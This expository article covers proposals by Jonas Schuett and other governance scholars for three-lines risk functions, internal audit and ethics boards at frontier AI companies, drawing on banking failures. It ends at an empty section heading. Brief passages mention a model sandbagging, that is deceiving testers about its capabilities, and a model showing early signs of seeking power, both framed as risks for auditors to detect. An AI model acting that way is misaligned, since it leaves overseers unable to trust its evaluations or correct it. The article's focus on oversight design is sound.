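# How governance scholars would design risk functions inside AI companies

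## Corporate risk functions and the banking model behind the proposals

Risk governance is the assignment of responsibility for managing, checking and overseeing risk within an organisation. Banks have dedicated departments that measure risk, others that watch for rule breaches, and auditors who examine the work of both. Since late 2022 a group of scholars, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in Oxford, has proposed that companies building advanced AI adopt similar structures. Their main proposals are the three lines model, an internal audit function and an AI ethics board. The three lines model divides risk work among those who create and manage risk, those who support and challenge them, and independent auditors, who make up the internal audit function. The ethics board advises and monitors a company's directors on ethical issues.

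The central author is Jonas Schuett, who was a research fellow at GovAI and a doctoral candidate in law at Goethe University Frankfurt when he published the first of these proposals. In an AI company, researchers, engineers, the legal and compliance department and perhaps a governance team all deal with risk in some way. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, observed that it is often unclear which of them is responsible for managing it. Without coordination, two teams may do the same work while no one handles some other risk. Schuett is mainly concerned with harm to people outside the company, and much less with lawsuits against the company or damage to its reputation.

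### What directors know

In a typical company, the shareholders own the business and elect a board of directors. The board sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. The executives, led by the chief executive officer (CEO), run the company from day to day. Some directors may also be executives, but holding management to account falls mostly to non-executive directors, who have no management post. They do much of their detailed work in board committees, such as an audit or risk committee.

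Non-executive directors work part-time and learn about the company largely from the executives they are supposed to oversee. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows more about the work and may have different aims. The board is the principal because it is legally responsible for risk oversight. The executives are its agents, and they may tell the board what they think it wants to hear.

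Directors recognise the difficulty. *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, Zhivitskaya's (2015) doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics, draws on 61 interviews, 15 of them with non-executive directors, and 17 weeks spent inside two large financial firms. "You're always less well-informed than the management", one director told her. Some tried to compensate by going to conferences and chatting informally with the risk staff, while others trusted their experience and instincts. Many were not experts in risk management, and almost everything they knew about the firm's risks came from inside the firm, yet regulators had come to treat them as a core control.

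A common response is to give the board two sources of information inside the company. The chief risk officer (CRO), the most senior executive responsible for risk management, reports how much risk the company is running. The chief audit executive (CAE) heads internal audit and reports to the board, usually through its audit committee. The CAE tells the directors how far they can trust the CRO's report. In Schuett's example, the CAE might warn them that the method for evaluating risks is flawed.

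### The three lines model

The best-known scheme for arranging these roles comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional body with more than 200,000 members. It published a version in 2013 as the "three lines of defense". In July 2020 the IIA (2020) announced a revision that dropped the word "defense", reasoning that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about protection. The revised model has the following actors and roles.

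| Actor | Role | Accountable to |
|---|---|---|
| Governing body, typically the board of directors | Sets direction and decides how much risk to accept; delegates to management; oversees internal audit | Stakeholders |
| Management, first line | Provides products and services and manages the risks that come with them | Governing body |
| Management, second line | Supplies expertise and support on risk; monitors and challenges the first line | Governing body |
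| Internal audit, third line | Gives independent assurance and advice on governance and risk management | Governing body |
| External assurance providers | Give further assurance to satisfy regulators, management or the board | Outside the organisation |

Assurance here means an evidence-based statement that controls or processes work as claimed. At a bank, the traders and their managers belong to the first line, and the risk control and compliance departments belong to the second. The first line remains responsible for managing risk, even when the bank hires specialists to help.

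The lines are roles and need not match departments. The IIA allows a team, or even one person, to hold both first-line and second-line responsibilities. It also allows the CRO or the head of compliance to report directly to the board, and regulators of financial institutions often require this. Even with excellent access to the board, a CRO is still part of the management team whose work the board is trying to judge. The second line is "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines", because its advice and challenges feed into management's decisions.

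Internal audit has stronger protections. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive (CAE), approves the audit plan and the resources for it, and meets the CAE without management present. Auditors have unrestricted access to the people, resources and data they need. They may not make management decisions or give assurance on an activity they run or have recently run. If a CAE also takes charge of part of compliance, the board has to bring in a qualified third party to examine that part. The CAE may still report to a senior manager for administrative purposes. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) also expects auditors to have regular contact with managers, because without it they will not learn how the organisation works.

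### Origins and spread

Nobody has established where the model came from. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, call its origins "opaque", and the candidates include military doctrine and sport. In 1999 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, recommended something similar: oversight by the board, by people outside the daily running of a business area, by direct line supervisors, and by independent risk management and audit functions. Schuett names two texts from 2003 as the probable first explicit mentions. Zhivitskaya reports that one of them, a paper by Roman Kräussl, used "lines of defense" to mean market discipline, regulation and surveillance of the whole financial system, not departments inside a firm.

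The other text is a report in which the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, noted that a number of firms had already adopted the three lines model. Banks seem to have been using it before any regulator asked them to. In the regulator's description, each line reported to a different part of executive management, so the model lacked the direct link between auditors and the board that the IIA now considers essential.

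The model was still obscure when the financial crisis began. The chairman of one bank's risk committee told Zhivitskaya that he had worked in banking for over a decade before he heard much about it, in 2007 or 2008. After the crisis, regulators blamed boards and senior managers for failing to consider the risks in their own strategies. In the UK, David Walker's 2009 review of bank governance led banks to set up board risk committees, and in 2012 the Basel Committee described the three lines in its guidance on internal audit. At an investment bank where Zhivitskaya worked as an observer in 2012, the CRO had previously reported only to the head of a business. By 2012 the CRO reported to the CEO, who also chaired the board, and to the board's risk committee. The bank had to consult that committee on the CRO's pay.

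Schuett cites two surveys on how widely organisations use the model. In 2015, 75% of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries said their organisation followed it. In 2021, 88% of 415 chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland said they had implemented it, and the figure for financial institutions was 96%. These figures probably overstate its use, because the first survey left out respondents who did not know the model and both surveys asked auditors, whose profession the model places close to the board.

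Implementing the "three lines of defence" can also mean many things. Zhivitskaya compared the diagrams that consultancies drew for their clients and found that PwC put human resources in the first line and KPMG put it in the second, while McKinsey in 2010 used the phrase for a scheme that had little to do with departments. New structures also did not necessarily bring new authority. Mongiardino's *Risk governance at large banks*, a study of the period after the crisis began, found only limited improvement despite pressure from markets and regulators.

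### Evidence that it works

Schuett considers the model effective if it helps an organisation reduce risks to an acceptable level, keeps managers and directors aware of the main ones, and ensures compliance with the rules. He found no high-quality study that tests whether the whole model does any of this. The closest was a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, which found that those following first-line and second-line practices more closely tended to perform better financially. But financial performance is a poor proxy for safety, particularly when other people bear the harm.

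Research on internal audit is more plentiful. In a 2020 study that Schuett cites, Carcello and colleagues surveyed 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany and compared audited and unaudited business units within the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. Comparing units within one company is sensible because it controls for many differences between companies. But the sample is small, and the study measured managers' perceptions. A manager whose unit has just been audited has reason to feel safer even if nothing has changed. Other studies associate internal audit with stronger internal controls and better detection and prevention of fraud.

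Schuett also concludes that we can learn little from history. Banks with three lines still had scandals, but they may have implemented the model badly, and the model may remain popular only out of habit. He suggests that better evidence is lacking because researchers cannot randomly assign governance structures to companies, and because no two companies implement the model in the same way, which makes comparison difficult. In a footnote, he credits the point about comparison to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. Scholars may also prefer to study financial results because practitioners care more about them.

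### Criticisms from banking

The most concrete criticisms come from cases in which all three lines existed but failed. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, begin with pay. The first line is supposed to be the most important control, but banks have rewarded it for generating revenue. Before the crisis, the Swiss bank UBS built up large positions in securities backed by US mortgages. The information was watered down as it was reported upward, and top management did not see the true exposure. Arndorfer and Minto suggest smaller bonuses, paid only to traders who meet a mandatory control target, but they admit that banks have yet to work out how to pay a trader who meets every control target and earns no revenue.

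A different weakness of the second line is its closeness to the people it monitors. Risk departments may report to the board on paper but deal with senior management every day, and over time they can come to share the risk-takers' outlook. Risk managers who keep their distance, however, may not understand the business well enough. The investment bank that Zhivitskaya observed wanted its central risk managers to spend time on the trading floor every week for this reason, but most said they could not always find the time. At an insurer, staff in the first and second lines received bonuses that depended partly on the company's results, while internal auditors did not. A new CRO decided that this gave the second line a conflict of interest and based its bonuses on personal performance alone. One senior employee thought this was a mistake, because he saw the purpose of challenging a proposal as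 helping the company earn a better return for the risk it took.

Expertise may matter as much as independence. Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year. The back office and the risk control departments noticed irregularities and made several inquiries, but Kerviel lied in response, and according to Arndorfer and Minto nobody in the second line pressed him hard enough. They note that first-line staff are still better paid and more senior than the people meant to question them. Internal audit also depends on individual skill, and on speed. Auditors at UBS reviewed the critical mortgage desk and found weak controls, but they took months to finish their report.

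Critics also suspect that the model can make matters worse by falsely reassuring people. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, in *Changing banking for good* (2013), likened governance at British banks to "Potemkin villages" that gave the appearance of control without the reality. Zhivitskaya quotes its verdict that the three lines had given a "wholly misplaced sense of security". The commission found that they blurred responsibilities and that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the front line. When several groups are in charge of a risk, each can assume that another has dealt with it. The commission nevertheless wanted to strengthen these functions by giving their heads direct access to the board and much better protection for their independence. It also recommended that banks assign every key responsibility to a named senior person.

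Cost is another problem. One director told Zhivitskaya that a bank could seat a risk officer beside every employee and be fairly safe, but that this would be expensive and the bank would not be a very nice place to work. Banks told the trade publication Risk.net, in *The three lines of defence*, that placing risk controllers within the first line had been costly and left it top-heavy. HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander were among the banks that had revised their frameworks, some by adding intermediate lines.

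None of the lines removes the dependence on information that the model is meant to reduce. Second-line staff may not realise that they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Zhivitskaya adds that every unit in the firms ultimately answered to the CEO, despite the extra reporting lines to board committees, so a unit could be less independent than it looked on an organisation chart.

### More lines, and the step from banks to AI

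Arndorfer and Minto propose a fourth line of external auditors and banking supervisors, who would exchange information with internal auditors in a triangular relationship. This answers the worry about the CEO, since a supervisor does not work for the bank. Arndorfer and Minto acknowledge that it also creates new difficulties. Someone has to decide who may see what, one bank's audit could expose confidential facts about another, and people may behave differently once they know that what they disclose will be shared. *Beyond the three lines of defense* (Vousinas, 2021) proposes five lines, with external audit among the additions. Schuett is unpersuaded by such extensions, citing the objection that extra lines over-complicate the model and pointing out that the alternatives are far less popular.

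Schuett accepts that the criticisms identify real shortcomings but denies that they discredit the model as a whole. He argues that its users have improved it over the years, and he quotes Davies and Zhivitskaya's judgement that no one has articulated a risk management system more carefully. This is a fair defence of the model as a starting point but weak evidence that it reduces risk. Blaming every failure on bad implementation would make it impossible to find fault with the design. FMSB's *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), from a standards body for wholesale financial markets, is more critical. It reports that problems large and small kept occurring at firms, and that the model at times looked badly designed, badly implemented or both.

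Better evidence from banks might not show whether the model works at AI companies. Schuett's reasons are that AI companies have an unusual focus on research and that AI is a general-purpose technology, so its risks are broader than those of other products and services. One could add that a bank's trading losses eventually appear in its own accounts, whereas harm to the public may never appear in an AI company's. The principal-agent problem applies more readily to AI companies, where part-time directors depend on executives for information much as bank directors do. Schuett expects the result to depend mostly on how a company sets up the model, and he thinks AI companies should ask how to implement it effectively rather than whether it is effective in general.

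## Schuett's three lines inside an AI company and the case for internal audit

Schuett posted his paper on the three lines model as a preprint in December 2022, and a journal published a revised version in 2023. He had found no detailed account of how an AI company could set up the model, and no thorough discussion of whether it should. He had in mind large technology companies such as Google and Microsoft, and smaller research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The two groups already overlapped, since Google's parent company owned DeepMind.

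### Who belongs to which line

In Schuett's mapping, the first line consists of AI researchers and product developers. They look for risks, estimate their likelihood and severity, and try to reduce them, for example by fine-tuning a model on carefully chosen data. Responsibility runs up a chain of managers. At a lab, it starts with the research leads, who run individual projects. At a large company, it starts with product managers. Where AI is only a component, as with the speech generator WaveNet in Google Assistant, it starts with whoever leads that component. The chain ends with an executive such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against splitting this final responsibility among several executives because each might then feel less responsible.

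The second line is mainly the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, with the CRO accountable for the risk management process as a whole. These teams write policies, train staff and supply expertise that researchers lack, such as knowledge of what a new law requires. They also check whether the first line's measures work, using indicators such as the number of incidents or the share of staff who have been trained. These indicators can mislead, since a rise in incidents may only mean that people have started to report them. A legal team is in the second line if it writes opinions for a product manager, but in the first if it has to ensure compliance itself.

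Internal audit is the third line. Its staff might interview research leads, attend development meetings or review company policies. They might also hire a red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, to check whether the first two lines overlooked a risk. Schuett wants them to examine how well the company has implemented the three lines model, and says an independent ethics board could share some of this work.

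### Where this leaves safety researchers

AI companies employ many people who work on technical safety, ethics or policy. Schuett thinks companies should generally avoid assigning them to the second line, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management. A company that wanted to use them anyway would have to prepare them, for instance with workshops.

This argument is brief, and it leaves the position of safety researchers somewhat unclear. A researcher who makes a model harder to misuse, or tests it before release, seems to be doing first-line work. If so, the second line should challenge the researcher's findings, and someone else has the formal duty to question a release. Safety researchers then don't have to police their colleagues. But whoever has that duty may understand the model less well than the researchers do, and a similar gap in understanding led risk staff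 at Société Générale to accept a trader's explanations. Schuett also expects the second line to advise on tests for dangerous capabilities, and in a small lab the safety researchers may be the only people who can.

Schuett's advice does not rule out a team created specifically to manage risk. Labs usually had no dedicated risk management team, though he named OpenAI's then-new Preparedness team as an exception. In 2024, he noted that this team dealt only with catastrophic risks, so it fell short of a central risk function for the whole company.

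### Large companies and small labs

Large technology companies already have risk teams and internal auditors, but these mostly focus on risks to the business, such as lawsuits. Schuett advises these companies to widen the duties of existing teams rather than create a separate AI risk team, which would be one more group to which everyone else could leave a problem. For the same reason, he would put AI auditors inside the existing internal audit function.

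Labs usually have neither a second nor a third line, so they would have to create new teams or at least give those duties to particular people. In Schuett's words, large companies need to "bring AI to internal audit", while labs need to "bring internal audit to AI". A single auditor would be a modest start, since that person would have to both follow the research closely and stand up to the people who run it.

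### Three claimed benefits

Schuett expects the three lines model to reduce harm in three ways. He raises objections to each, and he admits that he lacks good evidence and is relying on what seems plausible.

One benefit of the three lines model is that it can close gaps in coverage, where a risk has no clear owner or its owner lacks the time or knowledge to deal with it. Schuett considers whether such gaps are rare or concern only minor risks. He points to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that includes moderate and severe cases, but concedes that no public data show how many of them resulted from gaps in responsibility. He also considers the objection that able and willing staff matter more than any scheme, and answers that a company needs both. The argument about gaps is probably the weakest of his three, because the parliamentary commission found that the model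 blurred responsibilities at British banks.

The model could also expose practices that look good on paper but do not work. A company might rely on a single list of risks, fail to expect that someone would try to steal an unreleased model, or enter a figure on the wrong line of a risk register. Schuett would not want to rely on companies already being most careful when the stakes are highest, and he cites Anthropic's account of how difficult it had been to evaluate its models. Companies may also say that they already have people who look for such flaws, but as far as he knows, it is not those people's main job and they are not independent of management. He considers the possibility of exposing these flaws one of the best arguments for the model. It is more convincing than the argument about gaps, because people are bad at noticing errors in their own risk assessments and someone must be assigned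 to look for them.

The remaining benefit is a better-informed board. Schuett expects the improvement to be larger at labs than at large technology companies, most of which already have internal auditors, even if those auditors neglect AI. He gives three reasons not to rely on outside auditors instead: they may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and their audits usually cover only one point in time. A more troubling objection is that internal auditors in other industries often intervene too late, or team up with the managers they are supposed to monitor. Schuett attributes these failures to how companies set up the function and whom they choose for it.

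Schuett gives little weight to the model's other possible advantages. For example, he doubts that it would help labs much with hiring or make it cheaper for them to borrow.

### The argument for internal audit

Schuett devoted a separate paper to the third line, *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, which he posted in May 2023 and revised in October 2024 for the journal *Risk Analysis*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. The revised version starts from the difficulty of assessing the risks of advanced AI. Dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, many of the possible harms have no precedent, and assessment methods are much less mature than in aviation or nuclear power. Some of the companies' practices will therefore be flawed, and Schuett could not find a leading developer with a function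 responsible for checking them.

His main example is model evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Their results may mislead because the company never tested for some capability. Auditors could examine how the company chooses its tests and find out what other developers test for. A model may also behave differently in the real world than it does in a test. Auditors could try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would help decision-makers judge how much to rely on the tests.

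Another problem is that the people who build a model often evaluate it too, and because they want to release it quickly, they may play down a worrying result without realising it. Auditors could sit in on the discussion and challenge convenient interpretations. Schuett's last concern is that a model might one day deceive its testers about what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. He suggests that auditors with enough technical skill could test for deception themselves, and compares this to the work of a research team at Anthropic. That would go well beyond the usual role, since few internal auditors could do that team's job.

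Auditors could also check whether a company follows its safety framework, its published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. When Schuett revised the paper, the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all contained commitments to pause if safety measures were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the measures are adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company is following its framework only superficially.

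Some of these frameworks gave boards a direct part in decisions. OpenAI's allowed the board to overrule senior management, and Anthropic's required the board to approve changes to the framework. Schuett cites the conflict at OpenAI in November 2023 as a cautionary example. Directors dismissed the CEO, Sam Altman, and then had to resign after protests inside and outside the company. The directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett does not claim that internal audit would have changed the outcome. Even if an auditor warns directors that they are missing something, the auditor cannot make employees accept what the directors then decide.

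Finally, internal audit could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett imagines an engineer who believes a model shows early signs of seeking power. The engineer's research lead wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire anyone who speaks up. The engineer could go to internal audit, which is independent of management and can take the case to the board. Because the auditors work for the company, the engineer would not have to reveal sensitive technical details to outsiders. The auditors could also advise the engineer on what else to do. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

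### A hypothetical release decision

In a hypothetical case, a lab wants to release a new model. Under its safety framework, it may do so without extra safeguards only if the model solves at most 5 of 20 difficult hacking tasks. In the first line, the research lead's team runs the tests, the model solves 3, and the research lead recommends release.

The risk team, in the second line, asks how many attempts the testers allowed per task. They allowed one, but a determined criminal would make many. The testers repeat the test with ten attempts per task, and the model solves 5 tasks. The CRO reports to the CEO and the board's risk committee that the risk is within the company's limit, but with no margin.

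Internal audit, the third line, has spent the past month reviewing how the lab runs such tests. The auditors found that the testers had discarded several runs because of suspected software faults and kept no record of the details. The CAE tells the board's audit committee that the CRO reported the figures accurately, but that nobody can tell whether the discarded runs were valid, so the true number might be above 5. The CAE does not decide whether to release the model. The board can ask management to repeat the tests with outside specialists or to add the safeguards anyway.

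With only the CRO's report, the directors would have seen a model that passed. The CAE cannot tell them the true level of risk either, but can tell them not to rely on a narrow pass. The CAE can give this warning only because the auditors had already done their review. If they had started on the day of the decision, they would probably have finished after the release, much as the auditors at UBS took months to report on the mortgage desk.

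### Friction, capture and scarce people

Internal audit takes up the time of executives and senior researchers, who may find it bureaucratic or fear that it will expose flaws in their work. It can also delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4 in 2023. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods, and that correcting them could have taken weeks or months more. But he argues that a delay can also be in the company's interest, since Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Those mistakes were visible to everyone, though, and investors may not react the same way to a flawed risk assessment that no outsider knows about.

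The objection that management may capture internal auditors is harder to answer. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and Schuett calls this an ongoing challenge for every internal audit function. He therefore wants external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards to complement internal audit. Capture would also undermine the whistleblower channel, because an engineer who confided in an auditor close to management could be worse off than one who kept quiet.

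The benefits also depend on who does the auditing, and few people know both AI and internal audit. Schuett suggests that companies train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing, and that both groups use AI tools. They would have to develop their own methods, because none yet exist for auditing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. From research on IT audits, he concludes that auditors need enough time, prompt answers from the teams they examine and the support of senior management. Relying on that support is awkward because auditors must also remain independent of senior management.

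### Outside auditors as a complement

A board may hear from compliance staff, internal auditors and outside firms that test models. If they work in isolation, the directors can suffer from "assurance fatigue" and still miss an important risk. Combined assurance coordinates their work, usually with internal audit in a leading role. Without it, in Schuett's example, a board could believe its safety framework is effective, unaware that the company has not implemented parts of it.

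Schuett recommends that everyone who gives assurance use the same terms and risk categories, share information and submit integrated reports where appropriate. Integrated reports could hide a disagreement between two auditors, which may be what the directors most need to know about. Schuett admits that AI developers had little assurance to coordinate in 2024, because they arranged tests of their models but hardly any checks on their internal governance.

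Outsiders could carry out some of those checks. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), Homewood, Williams and colleagues, including Schuett, examine how an independent party could assess whether a company complies with its safety framework. They cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with upper management. They also discuss the drawbacks, which include fees, staff time and the risk of leaks. They cite a study that found third parties responsible for 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020. A compliance review also does not assess whether the framework itself is good, so a company could pass while following a weak one.

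Schuett now publishes as Jonas Freund and leads GovAI's risk management team, according to its profile *Jonas Freund*. Under that name he co-wrote two 2026 papers that focus on outsiders. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call for third-party auditors with deep access to non-public information to examine whole companies, including how they make safety decisions. They describe four AI Assurance Levels. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by it. Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels infeasible for now and recommend the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They too see auditing as a complement to internal safety practices.

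The other paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), does more to answer Schuett's original doubts about outsiders. It proposes that independent evaluators carry out continuous assessments inside a company, with access similar to an employee's, and that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. These evaluators would have the context that Schuett thought outsiders lacked and would see more than a snapshot. The evaluation organisation METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks probing the company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A second assessment, at OpenAI that summer, was less satisfactory. Evaluators spent six days on site investigating a security incident but could not query the model involved.

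An external evaluator with inside access and a route to the board would do much of what Schuett wanted from internal auditors in 2022. Internal auditors answer to the board, whereas outsiders depend on the terms they negotiate with the company. But outsiders can publish what they find, and Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter. Evaluators who stay for years may come to share the company's outlook, as risk managers in banks sometimes came to share that of traders.

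### Designing the function

Schuett did not work out how a developer would set up an internal audit function or what its staff would do from day to day. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) take up these questions in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, drawing on auditing standards and examples from other organisations. Their ratings of cost and disruption are informed judgements, not field-test results. They begin with what auditors should examine.

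| Type of audit | What auditors examine | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, filters that block harmful outputs | Quickly | High | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response | At a moderate pace | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Decision rights, board oversight, routes for raising concerns | Slowly | Low | Low |

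A model audit is the most direct way to learn about dangerous capabilities, but it does nothing to prevent theft of the model. System audits can establish whether the company would notice someone bypassing its safeguards, but not how often people succeed. Governance audits rely on interviews and documents, which makes them cheap but means they can miss what is happening in practice. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents but had not fixed known vulnerabilities. Combining all three types of audit costs the most but makes a company less likely to be misled in this way.

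Gomez and colleagues compare staffing internal audit with an in-house team, a fully outsourced one or a mixture of the two. In-house auditors know the company and can work within its security systems, but outsiders may suspect them of "marking one's own homework". Auditors recruited from the safety team have technical skill but are less independent, because they might end up auditing controls they recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period to prevent this. An outside firm can start quickly and brings experience from other clients, but the company has to share more secrets with it.

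They think a permanent CAE who brings in outside specialists is the most flexible arrangement. The CAE can keep the most sensitive material inside the company and let the specialists work from written answers. This protects secrets, but the specialists then have to trust some of what they were hired to check. Companies can also change their arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo began with fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

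AI companies change so quickly that it is difficult to decide how often to audit them. In most industries, auditors review high-risk areas about once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss about three releases. Quarterly audits would keep findings more current, but the interviews and paperwork would take safety staff away from their work. A rapid review of a single urgent problem takes six to eight weeks. Automated checks can run continuously, but someone has to check them. Gomez and colleagues would keep annual reviews for governance, audit the fastest-changing areas more often, and use automated checks mainly for systems.

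The last choice is how much the auditors may see. Organisation charts and board minutes carry little security risk, and auditors need them to plan their work. Descriptions of safeguards are more sensitive because an attacker could use them. Auditors also use interviews and incident records to check whether staff follow the procedures, which they cannot tell from documents alone. Technical material is the most dangerous, including the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). A leak could enable catastrophic harm, but auditors cannot properly audit a model without technical access. Gomez and colleagues suggest supervised rooms, time limits and recorded sessions to make this access safer. If a company still refuses, they want the auditors to offer only limited assurance and explain to the board how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

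## Designing an AI ethics board

Schuett wanted ethics boards to complement internal audit, partly because management may capture the auditors. He, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier worked out how to design such a board in a paper they posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2024. They define an ethics board by its role of advising and monitoring directors, but some of their examples fit this definition only loosely. Meta's Oversight Board rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council recommends whether projects should go ahead, so neither exists mainly to advise directors.

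A company that sets up an ethics board has to choose the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. For each choice, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier ask how the options would affect the board's ability to reduce risks to society. They had only a few real boards to learn from, some of which had failed, so most of their answers are informed judgements.

### Responsibilities

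The mildest task an ethics board could have is to give advice. It could argue for more safety research, caution against a military partnership, or warn that new investors will care more about profit than about the company's mission. Advice helps only if the directors take risks seriously and have the means to act on them. The authors would therefore like the ethics board to be able to speak directly to the directors, ideally to their risk committee.

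An ethics board has more influence when it oversees releases, because the company can still fix or withhold the model. The board could write general rules, such as releasing a small version first and a larger one only if nobody seriously misuses it. It could also review a particular model, check an existing review or commission a new one. Its oversight could extend to research papers, since malicious readers can misuse published findings.

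An ethics board could also interpret the company's ethics principles, which are usually vague, and decide whether a project violates one. Employees and campaigners can hold the company to its principles if they are public, but a company that adopted them for publicity will probably ignore the board's ruling. Other boards might focus on extreme risks, as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council did.

The most far-reaching task is to choose some of the company's directors, who can replace the CEO. Shareholders elect directors, so the ethics board would have to become a shareholder.

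### Inside or outside the company

An internal ethics board consists of employees. They know whom to ask, understand how the company works and see some information by default. But senior managers can dismiss them or close the board, which makes it hard for members to oppose a profitable project. The paper gives the example of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, senior researchers in AI ethics whom Google fired after they complained about a lack of diversity. Twitter dismissed several members of its ethical AI team in 2022. Neither case involved an ethics board, but managers could treat an internal board the same way.

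An external ethics board is legally separate from the company. For its Oversight Board, Meta appoints the trustees of a trust and funds it several years in advance. The trust funds a limited liability company, which contracts the people who decide the cases. They don't report to anyone at Meta, and Meta cannot easily threaten their pay over a single ruling. However, an external board takes longer to learn how the company works, and it depends on public information and whatever the company shares. Some governance scholars also expect few companies to accept such a board, because it would limit their freedom.

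An external board's lack of access is easier to fix than an internal board's lack of independence. An external board can ask for access, and the paper suggests that some members could attend research team meetings. An internal board has no comparable way to protect itself from the managers who employ it. However, a company can later withdraw the access it has granted to an external board.

### Members

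Google's experience in 2019 shows how much depends on the first appointments. Its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. Employees petitioned for their removal, another member resigned in protest, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it.

"How to Design an AI Ethics Board" suggests that a special committee should often choose the first members, as happened at Meta, and that the board should choose later ones itself. Otherwise the company could gradually fill the board with people who agree with management. But a badly chosen group would also choose its own successors. Removing a member should require a special majority and a serious reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct. Members should never lose their seats over the substance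 of their decisions.

The boards studied had between 5 and 22 members. Larger boards can take on more cases and include more kinds of expertise, but they find it harder to agree. Members who work more hours understand the company better, but qualified people rarely have the time. Meta reportedly paid its part-time members six-figure salaries. Axon, which makes Tasers and other police equipment, paid its ethics board members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two official annual meetings, or $15,000 for a member who attended both.

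In 2022 Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting its AI ethics board, and 9 of the board's 11 members resigned. The board needed a rule requiring Axon to consult it before announcing a new weapon, since better appointments would not have solved this problem.

### Votes and binding decisions

Procedural rules can determine whether a board acts at all. A quorum is the minimum number of members who must take part in a vote, so on a nine-member board with a quorum of seven, three absences prevent any decision. The paper warns that a high quorum or a demanding majority could bias a board towards inaction, and that a board that can meet only at the company's request may be unable to respond to an emergency. A deadlock blocks a release that needs the board's approval, but not one that goes ahead unless the board objects.

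Even a clear decision may not bind the company. The authors call a decision enforceable if the company is legally obliged to follow it and the board can take legal action to make it do so.

| Basis of the board's influence | What happens if the company refuses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The board has no legal remedy, but members can protest or resign | Axon's ethics board |
| Contract | The company typically owes compensation but does not have to follow the decision | Meta's Oversight Board |
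| Company law, through special shares or the company's charter | The board can typically enforce the right itself | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |

The paper argues that a company can break a contract and pay for the damage, whereas rights under company law determine who holds power in the company. If a trust has the right to elect a director, the company cannot pay the trust and keep someone else in the seat. Compensating an ethics board would be an especially poor remedy, because the public suffers most of the harm from a dangerous release. Courts sometimes order a party to perform a contract, so this difference is only a general tendency.

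Meta's promise may be weaker than the authors' account suggests. In an amendment to the trust agreement that the Oversight Board (2023) published, Meta says that it and its platforms "intend to follow" the board's decisions on individual pieces of content, which leaves more room for refusal than a promise to follow them.

A board without legal power can still publish its decisions, and its members can resign. Employees may also threaten to leave, which matters to a company that struggles to replace them. This pressure works best when the public can see the dispute, and is much less useful in a quiet disagreement about a confidential model.

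### Money and information

An ethics board may need anywhere from almost no money to tens of millions of dollars, depending on its duties. The paper identifies companies and philanthropists as the only plausible sources of funding. It favors an indirect arrangement, such as Meta's trust, because a company that pays the board directly can use the money as leverage over it.

Information is harder to obtain. A company can withhold facts, exaggerate good news, delay its answers or bury an important result in a long document. It may do some of this without meaning to mislead anyone. The authors advise the ethics board to build relationships with a few trusted employees and to compare several sources. Managers' reports may be too positive and whistleblowers' reports too negative. Internal auditors and external assurance providers are likely to be the most objective.

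### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

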